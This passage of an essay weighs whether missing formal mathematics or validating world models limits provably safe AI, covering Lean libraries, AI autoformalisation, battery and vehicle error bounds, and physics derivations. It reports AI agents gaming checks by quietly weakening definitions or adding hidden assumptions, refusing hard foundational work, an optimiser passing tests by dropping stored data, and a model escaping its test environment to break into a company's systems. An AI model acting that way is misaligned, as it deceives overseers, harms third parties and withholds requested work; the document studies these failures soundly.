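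Some of the mathematics missing from Lean has already been formalised in other proof assistants. Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, counted eight proof assistants with libraries of more than a million lines, including Isabelle and Rocq. Fabian Immler and Johannes Hölzl formalised the existence and uniqueness of solutions to ordinary differential equations in Isabelle in 2012, nine years before Mathlib had the existence theorem. Immler later verified an Isabelle program that computes guaranteed bounds on solutions. Hölzl also built a library of Markov chains, an area where several of formal-mathfin's entries assume their conclusions.

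In 2015, André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University released KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Hybrid systems switch between equations, as the battery charger does. A user can describe the charger's two equations and its switching rule directly, then use the proof rules to show that the charge stays within limits without solving either equation. Somebody could have used KeYmaera X to verify this charger ten years ago, however little Mathlib contained.

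These tools are weaker where Lean has recently improved. KeYmaera X handles ordinary differential equations, so it doesn't help with Brownian motion or with temperature across a battery pack. Combining different systems is also difficult, because a Lean proof cannot cite an Isabelle theorem. Someone must either prove the result again in Lean or build a reliable translator, which is one reason Goldhaber and Omohundro put translators on their list of projects.

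### How fast AI writes formal mathematics

The best evidence on speed comes from Rammal and colleagues at Meta. Their system, AutoformBot, can use thousands of AI agents to turn a textbook into Lean. One agent reads the book and plans the work, while others write the definitions and proofs, review them, and record lessons from failed attempts. The researchers ran the system on 26 open-access textbooks for about a week each. People sent at most a few messages of general advice a day, such as a suggestion to break a difficult task into smaller lemmas. The system produced more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other declarations in about 500,000 lines, nearly a quarter of the length of Mathlib.

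The system formalised 2,855 of the 4,007 statements it attempted, or 71.3%. The number of tokens used per formalised statement varied greatly by subject. A token is a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes, and the last column of the table shows all the tokens used on a book divided by the number of statements formalised.

| Textbook | Statements formalised | Tokens per formalised statement (millions) |
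|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 3 |
| Differential Geometry | 112 of 147 | 17 |
| Introduction to PDEs | 86 of 105 | 35 |
| Theory of Probability | 84 of 100 | 38 |
| Differential Analysis | 88 of 113 | 133 |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 613 |

A statement about Lie groups, which describe continuous symmetries such as rotations, cost about 180 times as much to formalise as one in real analysis. Some of this difference reflects the subject's difficulty, but Rammal and colleagues also found that the hardest statements often needed theory that was missing from Mathlib and not developed in the textbook. Missing foundations therefore still make AI formalisation much more expensive. Even so, AI formalised 86 statements about partial differential equations in roughly a week, which is remarkable for a subject in which Mathlib had "nothing basically" in 2023.

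The success rate relies on three AI judges, which decided whether each Lean statement matched the book and had a genuine proof. Human experts checked their verdicts on only one book. The agents could also assume results that a textbook cites without proving, and a theorem counted as a success even if it relied on a lemma from the same book whose proof was unfinished. So fewer than 2,855 statements may have proofs that don't depend on unproved results.

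However, the figures date from May 2026, and AI models have improved since. The choice of model also makes a large difference. With the same number of tokens, the same system completed 92% of the statements in a combinatorics textbook using Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rammal and colleagues estimate that their method is already cheaper per line than expert human work, though the code is worse. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposes to cover much more of mathematics for $112.5 million, which a government or a large AI company could afford.

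AI can also formalise research results. Rothgang's notable examples include a counterexample to the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Lean's timeline, people guided AI to produce a proof in July 2026 that the conjecture is false. The proof ran to 1.2 million lines, more than half the length of Mathlib. If AI can help formalise an argument that long, proof length is unlikely to hold back most theorems about batteries or brakes.

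Points and distances are easy to define in Lean, however, and the concepts in some other fields are harder. In February, *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026) pointed out that AI was solving other Erdős problems in Lean but couldn't attempt problems in the Langlands programme, a large area of number theory, because Lean lacked the definitions needed to state them.

### Wrong definitions and the review queue

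AI-written mathematics is also least reliable in its definitions. Rammal and colleagues saw agents replace a complex object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified version that spoiled many of the theorems depending on it. Stricter review reduced this kind of cheating, but the agents found subtler ways to hide it. Other agents refused to start on missing foundations, saying the task was too difficult.

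In the forum discussion that Buzzard started, Shreyas Srinivas described a similar failure with OpenAI's coding agent. He wanted it to formalise a well-known theorem about computers that must agree on a value even though one may crash. The agent handled the definitions well but then added very strong assumptions to important lemmas. When he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. He gave up after less than three hours. One short attempt with a model from early 2026 is weak evidence of what AI can do now, but it matches what Meta found on a much larger scale.

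Participants disagreed about how much work it takes to catch such errors. Buzzard thought people would need to verify the important definitions but that this wouldn't take long. Chris Henson, who mostly reads formalised computer science, said he spends considerable effort checking any definition that AI was involved in writing. People reviewing safety specifications face the same difficulty.

Mathlib deals with the problem by having experienced people review everything, but they can't keep up. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, a plan for the year to September 2026, calls the review queue "the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth" and reports about 300 proposed changes waiting. The same bottleneck led to *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can help with reviews. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman links the rising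 number of open proposals partly to AI coding tools, and Rothgang warns that AI-generated contributions could burn out reviewers. Between Rothgang's two talks, the number of theorems grew by 24%, while the number of reviewers grew by 13%, from 53 to 60.

One response is to build a separate library. According to Lean's timeline, Tau Ceti launched in July 2026 with AI writing and reviewing all the mathematics. People write the roadmaps, including one for partial differential equations, and the review rules, which require AI reviewers to look for empty or mistranslated statements. The founders accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They hope to earn trust by proving many theorems with each definition, since a faulty one should eventually give a result that mathematicians know is wrong. They will not submit material to Mathlib themselves, though Mathlib's contributors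 may adapt it. According to Reservoir's *TauCeti* page, at least one other AI-written library, Epsilon Eridani, already builds on Mathlib, Physlib and Tau Ceti.

The queue therefore limits Mathlib more than it limits a safety engineer, who can use formal-mathfin or Tau Ceti without waiting for anyone's approval. But she has to check the definitions her theorem depends on, and she may have to reconcile libraries that define the same object differently. Meta's 26 textbooks have this problem because the agents formalised each one separately. If the battery's random charge came from one library and its temperature from another, somebody would have to prove that the two libraries' definitions of a random quantity agree. This is tedious, but AI can do much of the work and Lean can check the result.

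### Which gaps are likely to last

Library coverage is no longer a serious constraint for ordinary differential equations and switching systems, and users of Isabelle or KeYmaera X have had adequate coverage for years. Continuous random processes were a real obstacle until 2026. A battery model with one source of noise and constant coefficients is now easy to formalize, and the continuity proof for more general equations is a textbook result that somebody could add soon.

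Formal libraries still lack some of the mathematics needed for models with several sources of noise, sudden failures, or heat and fluid flow in complicated shapes. Evidence from Meta suggests that AI can now fill gaps in standard theory within weeks, with computing as the main cost and people mainly checking definitions. These costs are likely to keep falling. Missing mathematics may still be the main constraint on a project that needs such theory this month, but it would be a mistake to plan a ten-year research programme around that.

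AutoformBot works from textbooks that already contain the definitions and most of the arguments, but engineering models also depend on facts that aren't in any textbook, such as the wear on a particular brake or how a certain factory's battery cells fail. AI can quickly write a formal model with a symbol for each unknown quantity, but it can't find the values in a formal library.

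## The case that checking models against the physical world is the main obstacle

People on the other side of the debate think the hardest part of an engineer's work is showing that her world model is close enough to reality for a safety proof to matter. She would still have to do this even if AI could write any formal mathematics she asked for within a day.

### What the critics argue

Dickson points out that proofs work on symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of written rules for a prover to use. Getting the starting data is also difficult. To predict what a new virus will do to a patient, a simulation needs the laws that govern cells and a detailed description of that patient's cells.

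Dickson thinks we are far from being able to simulate a human body or collect the data needed to start the simulation. In 2022, perhaps the most advanced simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating all of them for a year would take roughly a billion billion times as much computation, even if each were that simple. Dickson also cites a Google project that took several years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain. Both techniques have probably improved since, but not by factors this large.

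Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Researchers have to infer those facts from data. Whether anyone can derive ordinary engineering models from fundamental physics is a separate dispute.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, makes a related argument in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs and likes formal verification, but he thinks many papers overstate what it can do. He distinguishes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. For the hospital's emergency battery, the property might be that patients' ventilators never stop. The specification might require the charge to stay above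 zero, the implementation is the program that controls charging, and reality includes the wiring. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but the ventilators may still stop because the voltage drops too low while some charge remains, or because a terminal has corroded.

He thinks adding a world model to the proof does not remove the difficulty, because somebody then has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

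His main example is DNA synthesis. He reads Tegmark and Omohundro as asking for machines that prove each sequence safe for humans before making it, and he thinks this would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and only recently noticed that some of it assembles into rectangles in the gut.

This objection is convincing against a proof that a sequence is harmless, but there are easier things to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and an engineer could prove, without simulating a human body, that it never makes a sequence that matches. But biologists have to supply the list, so how much safety the proof provides still depends on what they know. A pathogen that nobody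 has listed would pass the check, and so might several harmless-looking fragments that a customer later joins together.

Dickson also gives the example of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which used a formal verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that certain design faults would not make the software fail, but it proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. The other failures include broken parts as well as wrong models, so the example shows how little software verification covers, but not how much harm model errors cause.

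Some people who promote formal methods for AI security agree with much of this. They describe a proof as one layer of defence among several. A proof can rule out mismatches between the program and its specification, but attackers can still exploit mismatches between the specification and the world, or side channels, such as a chip's power consumption, which the model of the program leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

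These points support an argument about the value of adding to the library:

1. Total risk can be as high as about ε + δ, the proved bound plus the model doubt.
2. For systems that deal with people, living bodies or open surroundings, δ is much larger than the ε that a proof can reach.
3. Only observations of the real system reduce δ, and a mathematical library contains no observations.

It follows that a richer library would help engineers reduce ε, which is already the smaller term, while total risk would hardly change.

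The first premise is arithmetic. The third is a little too strong, because mathematics can help an engineer prove her theorem for a wider class of models or design a better runtime monitor. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is a claim about how well people can model such systems.

Experienced safety engineers tend to support this view. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. They think that working out what a system may assume about its environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of building it. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

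In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers about computer-controlled physical systems, or about four per paper. They labelled each assumption by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the model, 14.3% concerned whether the model was faithful to the real machine, and only 8.5% concerned sensors and perception, even though a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can hit that person. The researchers suspect that many papers take good perception for granted. The survey does not show how often the assumptions were false, but a person has to check each one outside the proof.

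### Two mistakes about the battery

The hospital's battery shows how a correct proof can rest on a false assumption. In the model, the battery loses charge at each step with probability 1/3, and the proved risk that it ever runs flat, starting from 10 units, is about 0.001.

Suppose the true probability of a loss is 0.4. For any loss probability q below one half, the risk from 10 units is (q/(1 − q))¹⁰. With q = 0.4 this is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017, some 18 times the proved figure. The certificate V(m) = 2⁻ᵐ has also stopped working, because its average after the next step is

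0.6 × 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + 0.4 × 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵐ × (0.3 + 0.8) = 1.1 × 2⁻ᵐ.

On average, it now rises by 10% per step, but the proof requires that it not rise at all. Lean would still correctly accept the proof, because the theorem is about a battery whose loss probability is 1/3.

The other mistake is to leave out the battery's maximum charge. If the battery holds at most N units, then N losses in a row will empty it, whatever its charge. The probability of this is (1/3)ᴺ, which is small but never zero, and the battery faces it again every N steps, so it will certainly run flat eventually. How long this takes depends heavily on the size of the battery.

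| The real battery | Risk of ever running flat from 10 units |
|---|---|
| Loss probability 1/3, no maximum (as in the model) | 0.001 |
| Loss probability 0.4, no maximum | 0.017 |
| Loss probability 1/2, no maximum | Certain |
| Loss probability 1/3, holds 20 units | Certain, after about 6.3 million steps on average |
| Loss probability 1/3, holds 10 units | Certain, after about 6,100 steps on average |

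If each step takes a minute, the larger battery lasts about 12 years on average and the smaller one about four days. So a missing feature can be harmless in practice or disastrous, and the proof cannot show which because it leaves the feature out.

Observation can correct the first mistake. If the steps are independent, the share of losses in n observed steps will be within 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n) of the true probability 95% of the time. To bring this margin down to 0.01 when q is 1/3, the engineer needs

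n = 1.96² × (1/3 × 2/3) / 0.01² ≈ 8,500

observations, or about six days' worth at one a minute. An error as large as 0.4 instead of 1/3 would probably show up within a few hundred. But precision is expensive, because a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many observations. A margin of 0.001 would take about 850,000 steps, or more than a year and a half. Even a margin of 0.01 leaves considerable doubt about the risk, since the formula raises the odds to the tenth power. Loss probabilities between 0.323 and 0.343 give risks between about 0.0006 and 0.0015.

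The missing maximum is different because more measurements may not reveal it. If the engineer takes her measurements while the battery is half full, the estimated loss probability settles on 1/3, which is correct, and every further observation makes her more confident in it, but no number of them will reveal the maximum. One full charge would reveal it, but only if somebody thinks to record what happens then. Other missing features are harder to find. For example, the cells may lose capacity after five winters, or the hospital may buy a scanner next year that uses twice as much power.

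Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that no reasoning inside a model can establish that the model leaves out nothing important, because that is a claim about the world outside it. The engineer can add the maximum charge to her model, but she then has to ask whether the larger model leaves anything out. Krentsel and colleagues accept that formalisation helps to expose assumptions. For example, an engineer who has to write down the set of possible charges in Lean might well notice that she has allowed a battery to hold a million units.

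### How small errors grow

When a model is a differential equation, Grönwall's inequality shows how far an engineer can rely on small errors in the model causing only small errors in its predictions. *The Gronwall Inequality* (Howard, 2025) presents it as a way to estimate the difference between the solutions of two different equations. Here, one equation describes the real system and the other is the model.

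Take a vehicle moving along a line. Suppose that at any given position, the real velocity and the modelled velocity differ by at most D. Suppose also that the modelled velocity changes by at most L for each metre of position. If the real vehicle and the modelled one start in the same place, the gap u between them grows for two reasons. The model is wrong about the velocity at the vehicle's real position, which adds up to D. The model also puts the vehicle in the wrong place, where the velocity may differ by a further Lu. The gap therefore grows at a rate of at most Lu + D, and solving for u gives

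u(t) ≤ (D/L)(eᴸᵗ − 1).

If L is 1 per second and the velocity error D is 0.01 metres per second, the bound is about 1.5 metres after 5 seconds and 220 metres after 10, by which time the prediction is useless.

Better measurement helps little. With D at 0.01 metres per second, the bound reaches one metre after 4.6 seconds. If the engineer makes her model ten times more accurate, the bound reaches one metre after 6.9 seconds, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 2.3 seconds. An error in the starting position grows in the same way. Misplacing the vehicle by one centimetre can alone add 220 metres of error after 10 seconds. Dickson's concern about starting data therefore applies to simple machines with unstable motion as well as to human bodies.

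According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gronwall lemma*, some systems reach these bounds exactly. For example, suppose a model says that a vehicle's velocity in metres per second equals its position in metres, so a vehicle that starts at zero stays there. The real vehicle also starts at zero, but always moves 0.01 metres per second faster than the model predicts for its current position. After 10 seconds, the modelled vehicle has not moved and the real one is 220 metres away. A ball resting on the crest of a hill is broadly similar, since the slightest push decides where it ends up.

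Mathlib already has the mathematics needed here. Its *Grönwall's inequality* page gives a bound of exactly this form, including the term for an initial error, and uses it to limit the distance between exact or approximate solutions of a differential equation. An engineer can cite the bound in a line, work out L from the model's equations, and have Lean check the result. But D compares the model with the real vehicle, so she has to measure it. D must also hold at every position and in all the conditions the theorem covers, but her tests sample only some of them.

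Models that move in random steps, like the first version of the battery, have a similar rule. Suppose that in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within η of the true one. We can imagine running the model and the real system side by side, with the same random draws as far as possible. At each step they move in the same way with probability at least 1 − η, so they are still together after T steps with probability at least (1 − η)ᵀ. The probability of a collision within T steps, or of any other event, therefore differs between the two by at most

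1 − (1 − η)ᵀ ≤ Tη.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general version and show that the first expression is the best possible bound. This bound has the same form as the rule from Dalrymple and colleagues, but their rule covers a model that has a small chance of being wrong at each step, while this one covers a model whose probabilities may be slightly wrong at every step.

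If η is again one in a million and there are ten steps a second, Tη reaches 0.036 after an hour, or 36,000 steps. Even with a proved bound of one in a billion, an engineer could then claim only that the chance of harm in an hour is below about 3.6%. Reducing Tη to one in a billion would require an η of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Nobody could establish such a small error by observation alone. As a rule of thumb, ruling out an event with probability η per step takes about 3/η steps without seeing it, or about three billion hours in this case. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly calculate that showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. One reason for wanting a proof is to avoid testing on that scale, but if the engineer has to validate the model purely by observation, the proof only moves the burden from testing the machine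 to testing the model.

But both rules describe the worst case and can be far too pessimistic. When the battery's true loss probability is 0.4, η is about 0.067 and Tη reaches 1 after 15 steps, so the rule no longer limits the risk. Yet the actual risk of ever running flat rises only from 0.001 to 0.017.

### What changes when a capable AI relies on the model

Engineers have lived with imperfect models for centuries. A capable AI makes them more dangerous in two ways.

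Deploying an AI system may put it in conditions where nobody has checked the model of the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should assume this will happen, because using powerful AI creates new situations. One of their examples is a self-driving car with a good record over a million miles. If people get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the record no longer shows that the car is safe.

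An AI that plans with a model may also favour actions that the model is wrong about, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a model correctly gives the risk of 999 routes as one in a thousand, but shows no risk for one more route, whose real risk is one in ten. A driver who chooses at random will take that route about once in a thousand trips, while a planner that minimises the modelled risk will take it every time. The planner therefore always chooses the most dangerous route, although the model is accurate for 99.9% of them. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the actions an AI will choose.

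*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. The paper proves that when an AI can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same value. This holds even if the AI considers only policies that are already close to the best. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states, and the misranking it proves may be too small to matter.

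The paper also puts a limit on how large a misranking can be, and that limit depends heavily on the planning horizon. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 points and the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.001. If the AI plans about 10 steps ahead, a policy the model ranks lower than another can be better in reality by at most 0.1 points, out of a possible 10. If it plans 100 steps ahead, the limit is 10 points out of 100, so planning ten times further ahead makes the possible loss a hundred times larger.

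Similar problems occur in practice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, reports that errors accumulate over imagined sequences of events and that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robots inside a learned simulator, describes how the simulator's errors build up over long runs until it shows a robot succeeding at a task it would fail in reality. Training then rewards the robot for pursuing the false success. *WoVR* reduces the problem by starting the simulated runs close to the decisive moments of a task, so that errors have less time to build up.

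Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimiser tasked with speeding up a program that stores values and returns them on request. It made the program about six times faster by not storing the values at all. The benchmark produced its test values from a predictable formula, so the program could recalculate them instead. The new program passed every correctness test, but it would have lost all of a real customer's data. Part of the mistake was in the requirements, which did not state that the program must keep whatever values it receives. The rest was in the model of the program's surroundings, in which all values were predictable.

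In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in its test environment, reached the internet and broke into production systems at the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers. The people running the test had assumed that the environment was isolated, and this assumption was in effect their world model. Neither case involved a formal proof, but they show that an AI can find and exploit a false assumption that its developers overlooked. It could do the same with a false assumption in a theorem. Krentsel and colleagues add that extra AI reviewers are of limited help if they all work from the same faulty description of the world.

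Planning with a learned model sometimes works. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual scores on a simulated task in which a controller swings a two-part pendulum upright. The predicted scores stayed close to the actual ones, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. This is encouraging for machines that can correct themselves quickly, but less so for actions that cannot be undone, such as releasing a synthesised organism.

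### Where the argument is weaker

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the claim that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to an appropriately weak guarantee. This would keep the guarantee from being overstated, but it would also confirm that the model limits the guarantee's strength. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing to proof, since testing also relies on the future resembling the past. But the argument does not help the case for larger libraries, because it implies that checking assumptions is hard for everyone.

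One interesting reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but an attacker only needs predictions good enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof needs a model accurate for every action the system might take. The AI's predictions may also be in a form that people cannot inspect.

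The argument is weakest for digital systems. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the rules of logic determine the right answer for each. If the requirement concerns only the sum, the model can cover everything relevant. Temperature, power consumption and manufacturing faults would each need another model.

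*ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) does something similar for programs on small industrial controllers. Its central theorem guarantees that the model includes every state the physical device can reach, provided that the model has the right number of bits for an integer and the right range for each input. On a device with 16-bit integers, an ordinary signed integer cannot exceed 32,767, so a program that counts milliseconds goes wrong after 33 seconds, even if it was proved correct for larger integers. But an engineer can look up the number of bits in the manufacturer's documentation. When validation means checking a short list of documented facts, missing proofs or missing mathematics can easily be the larger problem.

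Errors also matter much less in stable systems. Suppose the vehicle's steering reduces any gap u between the real and modelled positions at a rate of cu. The gap then grows at a rate of at most D − cu, so it can never exceed D/c. If c is 1 per second and D is still 0.01 metres per second, the prediction is never wrong by more than one centimetre. Grönwall's inequality with L = 1 would allow an error of 220 metres after 10 seconds for the same vehicle, because it does not account for the direction of the correction. Better mathematics therefore gives a much tighter guarantee from the same measurements. The engineer still has to confirm that the steering corrects errors at the assumed rate, which it may not do on ice.

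Physical understanding can also replace a lot of observation. Aircraft meet the target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours without first being tested for that long, which would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if assessors are already 95% confident that a design contains no faults, testing without failures supports a prediction for about ten times as long as the test. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failures may be enough to begin, and each year of safe flying then supports a prediction for the next. This only works if the future resembles the past and engineers understand the design well. Bloomfield and Rushby do not think anyone understands the inside of a machine-learning system well enough, so they would surround it with simpler safeguards.

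Finally, engineers can often use a wide margin instead of an accurate model. If the hospital knows only that the battery's loss probability is at most 0.4, it can start with 18 units of charge instead of 10. The risk is then at most (2/3)¹⁸, or about 0.0007, which is below the original figure. The eight extra units make thousands of measurements unnecessary, but they don't correct for a maximum charge that the model leaves out.

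Bridges became much safer as engineers combined theory with experience. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without proof assistants, so it is evidence for the value of better theories of how structures carry loads, but much weaker evidence for the value of machine-checking those theories.

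## Whether engineering models can be derived from fundamental physics in a proof assistant

The argument against richer libraries depends on the assumption that an engineer can learn nothing about the real world from a library. That assumption would be false if she could derive her models from physical laws that physicists have already tested thoroughly. A proof that her model of a brake follows from those laws would be a good reason to trust the model, and a library could supply most of the proof. Dickson denies that physics has a complete set of rules to start from, but Omohundro thinks it does, at least for anything an engineer is likely to build.

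### Omohundro's stack of models

Omohundro relies on a paper by the physicist Sean Carroll, *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. Carroll argues that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary human experience. These laws, which he calls the core theory, combine the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. There may be deeper physics, but Carroll thinks it affects daily life only through the core theory.

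His claim covers energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle and gravity weaker than that near a black hole or neutron star. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so batteries and brakes are well within these limits. A few cosmic rays exceed the energy limit by a factor of a billion, but Omohundro thinks an attacker would find such particles extremely difficult to produce.

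Omohundro says that most branches of engineering use a stack of models in which each layer justifies the one above. For example, a chip designer works with a digital model of zeros and ones, which rests on a model of the chip's physical layout, which in turn rests on electrodynamics and the physics of solid materials. If the layout follows the manufacturer's design rules, the chip should behave as the digital model predicts. Omohundro wants engineers to formalise such models in Lean and prove theorems about them.

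Gravity gives a simple example of a proof that connects two layers. Engineers usually treat gravity as constant, but according to Newton's law it weakens with height. At a height h above the ground it is 1/(1 + h/R)² times as strong as at ground level, where R is the Earth's radius. This factor is never less than 1 − 2h/R, so at the top of a 100-metre tower the constant model is wrong by at most about 0.003%. Lean could easily check this bound, and the engineer would know how much error to allow for.

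However, the proof doesn't establish how strong gravity is at the foot of the tower. Gravitational acceleration ranges from about 9.78 metres per second squared at the equator to 9.83 at the poles, a difference of about 0.5%. If she uses the wrong value, her error may be more than 150 times the error that the proof bounds.

Omohundro accepts that engineers need measurements as well as fundamental physics to build their models, but says that a better understanding of the physics reduces the number of experiments they need. A mechanical engineering handbook he recommends contains differential equations for bearings, gears and springs, but also tables of values such as the viscosity of lubricants.

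He also has a good answer to the objection that nobody could simulate a complicated system from its basic laws. A proof need not simulate anything. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, where v is the weight's speed and x its distance from rest. Since ½mv² is never negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. Friction only removes energy, so the limit still holds for a real spring with friction. An outside push could break it. Proofs of this sort avoid Dickson's enormous computing costs where somebody can find a suitable quantity to track, which is much harder for a human body than for a spring.

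### The freezing of water

In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a sceptic offered to bet that some common experience depends on physics nobody yet understands, and added that quantum field theory calculations are far too large to use for modelling everyday things. A commenter who had worked in molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms and molecules, took Omohundro's side. Physicists know how quantum field theory reduces to quantum mechanics and chemistry, how those reduce to the theories of fluids and solids, and what they leave out at each step. For example, they ignore the gravitational pull between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water because they know it is far too weak to matter.

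The sceptic replied that physicists simplify in one way for optical fibres and in another for friction or semiconductors, often without knowing how the different levels of description connect. They rely on measurements at the higher level, which can give smaller errors than a calculation from the bottom up. Engineers then build in wide margins to limit the effects of whatever their models miss. The sceptic doubted that a well-educated person who knew quantum field theory, but had never seen water freeze, could predict the details of how it freezes under pressure, such as the formation of a dense kind of ice called Ice VII.

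Omohundro's defender then went through the steps for water. Gravity and the weak nuclear force can be ignored. The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and supercomputers can calculate the proton's mass from the theory quite well. But in 2024 they could handle only about two protons or neutrons together, by the defender's estimate, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. Physicists therefore use an approximate model of the nucleus. The theory of the remaining ingredients, which are nuclei, electrons and light, has passed tests as precise as one part in a hundred million. For large numbers of molecules, researchers need further approximations.

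The defender argued that these later steps deserve trust because researchers were evidently not adjusting their calculations to get the right answer. For decades, the main practical method for calculating the behaviour of electrons in solids underestimated the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current in a semiconductor, and everybody in the field knew this. This is good evidence that the researchers were honest, but it also helps the sceptic, because researchers learned how large the error was by comparing the results with experiments, and a formal derivation would need a proved limit on it in advance.

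The limit would have to be very tight. Water freezes at the temperature where ice and liquid have the same free energy, a quantity that accounts for both energy and disorder. Near that temperature, the difference in free energy changes by only about 22 joules per mole for each degree, so an error of 1,000 joules per mole in calculating it shifts the predicted freezing point by about 45 degrees. Chemists often consider a calculation of a reaction's energy accurate even when its error is four times that large.

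By the end, the defender claimed only that a computer with unlimited power could predict the freezing point correctly by running the Standard Model without approximations. That is quite likely true, but no engineer has such a computer. The defender probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. Another commenter pointed out that Carroll himself claims only that "one particular level in one limited regime is now understood". Knowing the laws at that level doesn't provide a usable derivation of the levels above.

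### From colliding spheres to fluid equations

In 1900 David Hilbert asked mathematicians to treat physics axiomatically, and he later asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, gave such a derivation of the equations of fluid flow from Newton's laws.

They start with N identical hard spheres of diameter b in a box with sides of length 1. The opposite faces of the box join up, so a sphere that leaves on one side comes back on the other. The spheres move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. The proof has two steps:

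1. Let the number of spheres grow and their diameter shrink, while the collision rate C = Nb² stays fixed. The gas then follows the Boltzmann equation, which tracks how many particles are at each place with each velocity.
2. Let C grow. The Boltzmann equation then leads to the standard fluid equations: Euler's for a compressible gas without viscosity, and the Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations for a slow flow with viscosity and heat.

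The first step was harder because the Boltzmann equation treats particles as independent before they collide, but particles that have already interacted, directly or through others, may not be independent. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the equation holds for a short time, but the second step needs it to hold for longer and longer as collisions become more frequent. Kenig (2026) explains in *On particles and waves* that repeated collisions become increasingly likely in a closed box, and that Yu Deng and colleagues showed that their effect is statistically negligible. Getting from Lanford's theorem to this result took mathematicians half a century, even for extremely simple molecules. AI may make later derivations much quicker.

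The theorem has the form that Omohundro wants, with stated assumptions and limits on the error. The spheres must start with random and almost independent positions and velocities. The Boltzmann equation must have a well-behaved solution for the whole period, with very few extremely fast particles, and the fluid equations must have a smooth solution. Under these assumptions, the error in the first step is at most bᶿ for some fixed positive θ. The error in the second step is at most a constant times 1/C for the Euler equations, or 1/C^(3/2) for the slower flow. The theorem gives no values for θ or the constants, so an engineer could not use these limits to calculate a percentage error.

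Another condition rules out nearly every practical use of the theorem. Even for a short period, C must be much smaller than √(ln ln(1/b)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For air in a box one metre wide, b is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so this limit is about 1.75, while C is about 3.4 million. For the limit to reach even 10, 1/b would need about 10⁴³ digits. Deng and colleagues think their methods would be hard to extend to longer times. The difficulty is in the proof, since engineers have used these equations successfully for air for more than a century, and their measurements are much better evidence for the equations than the theorem is.

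The derivation also leaves out a good deal of what real fluids do:

- The box has no walls, so nothing drags on the fluid as the inside of a pipe would.
- Perfectly smooth spheres cannot store energy by spinning, as air molecules do, so the gas has the wrong heat capacity for air.
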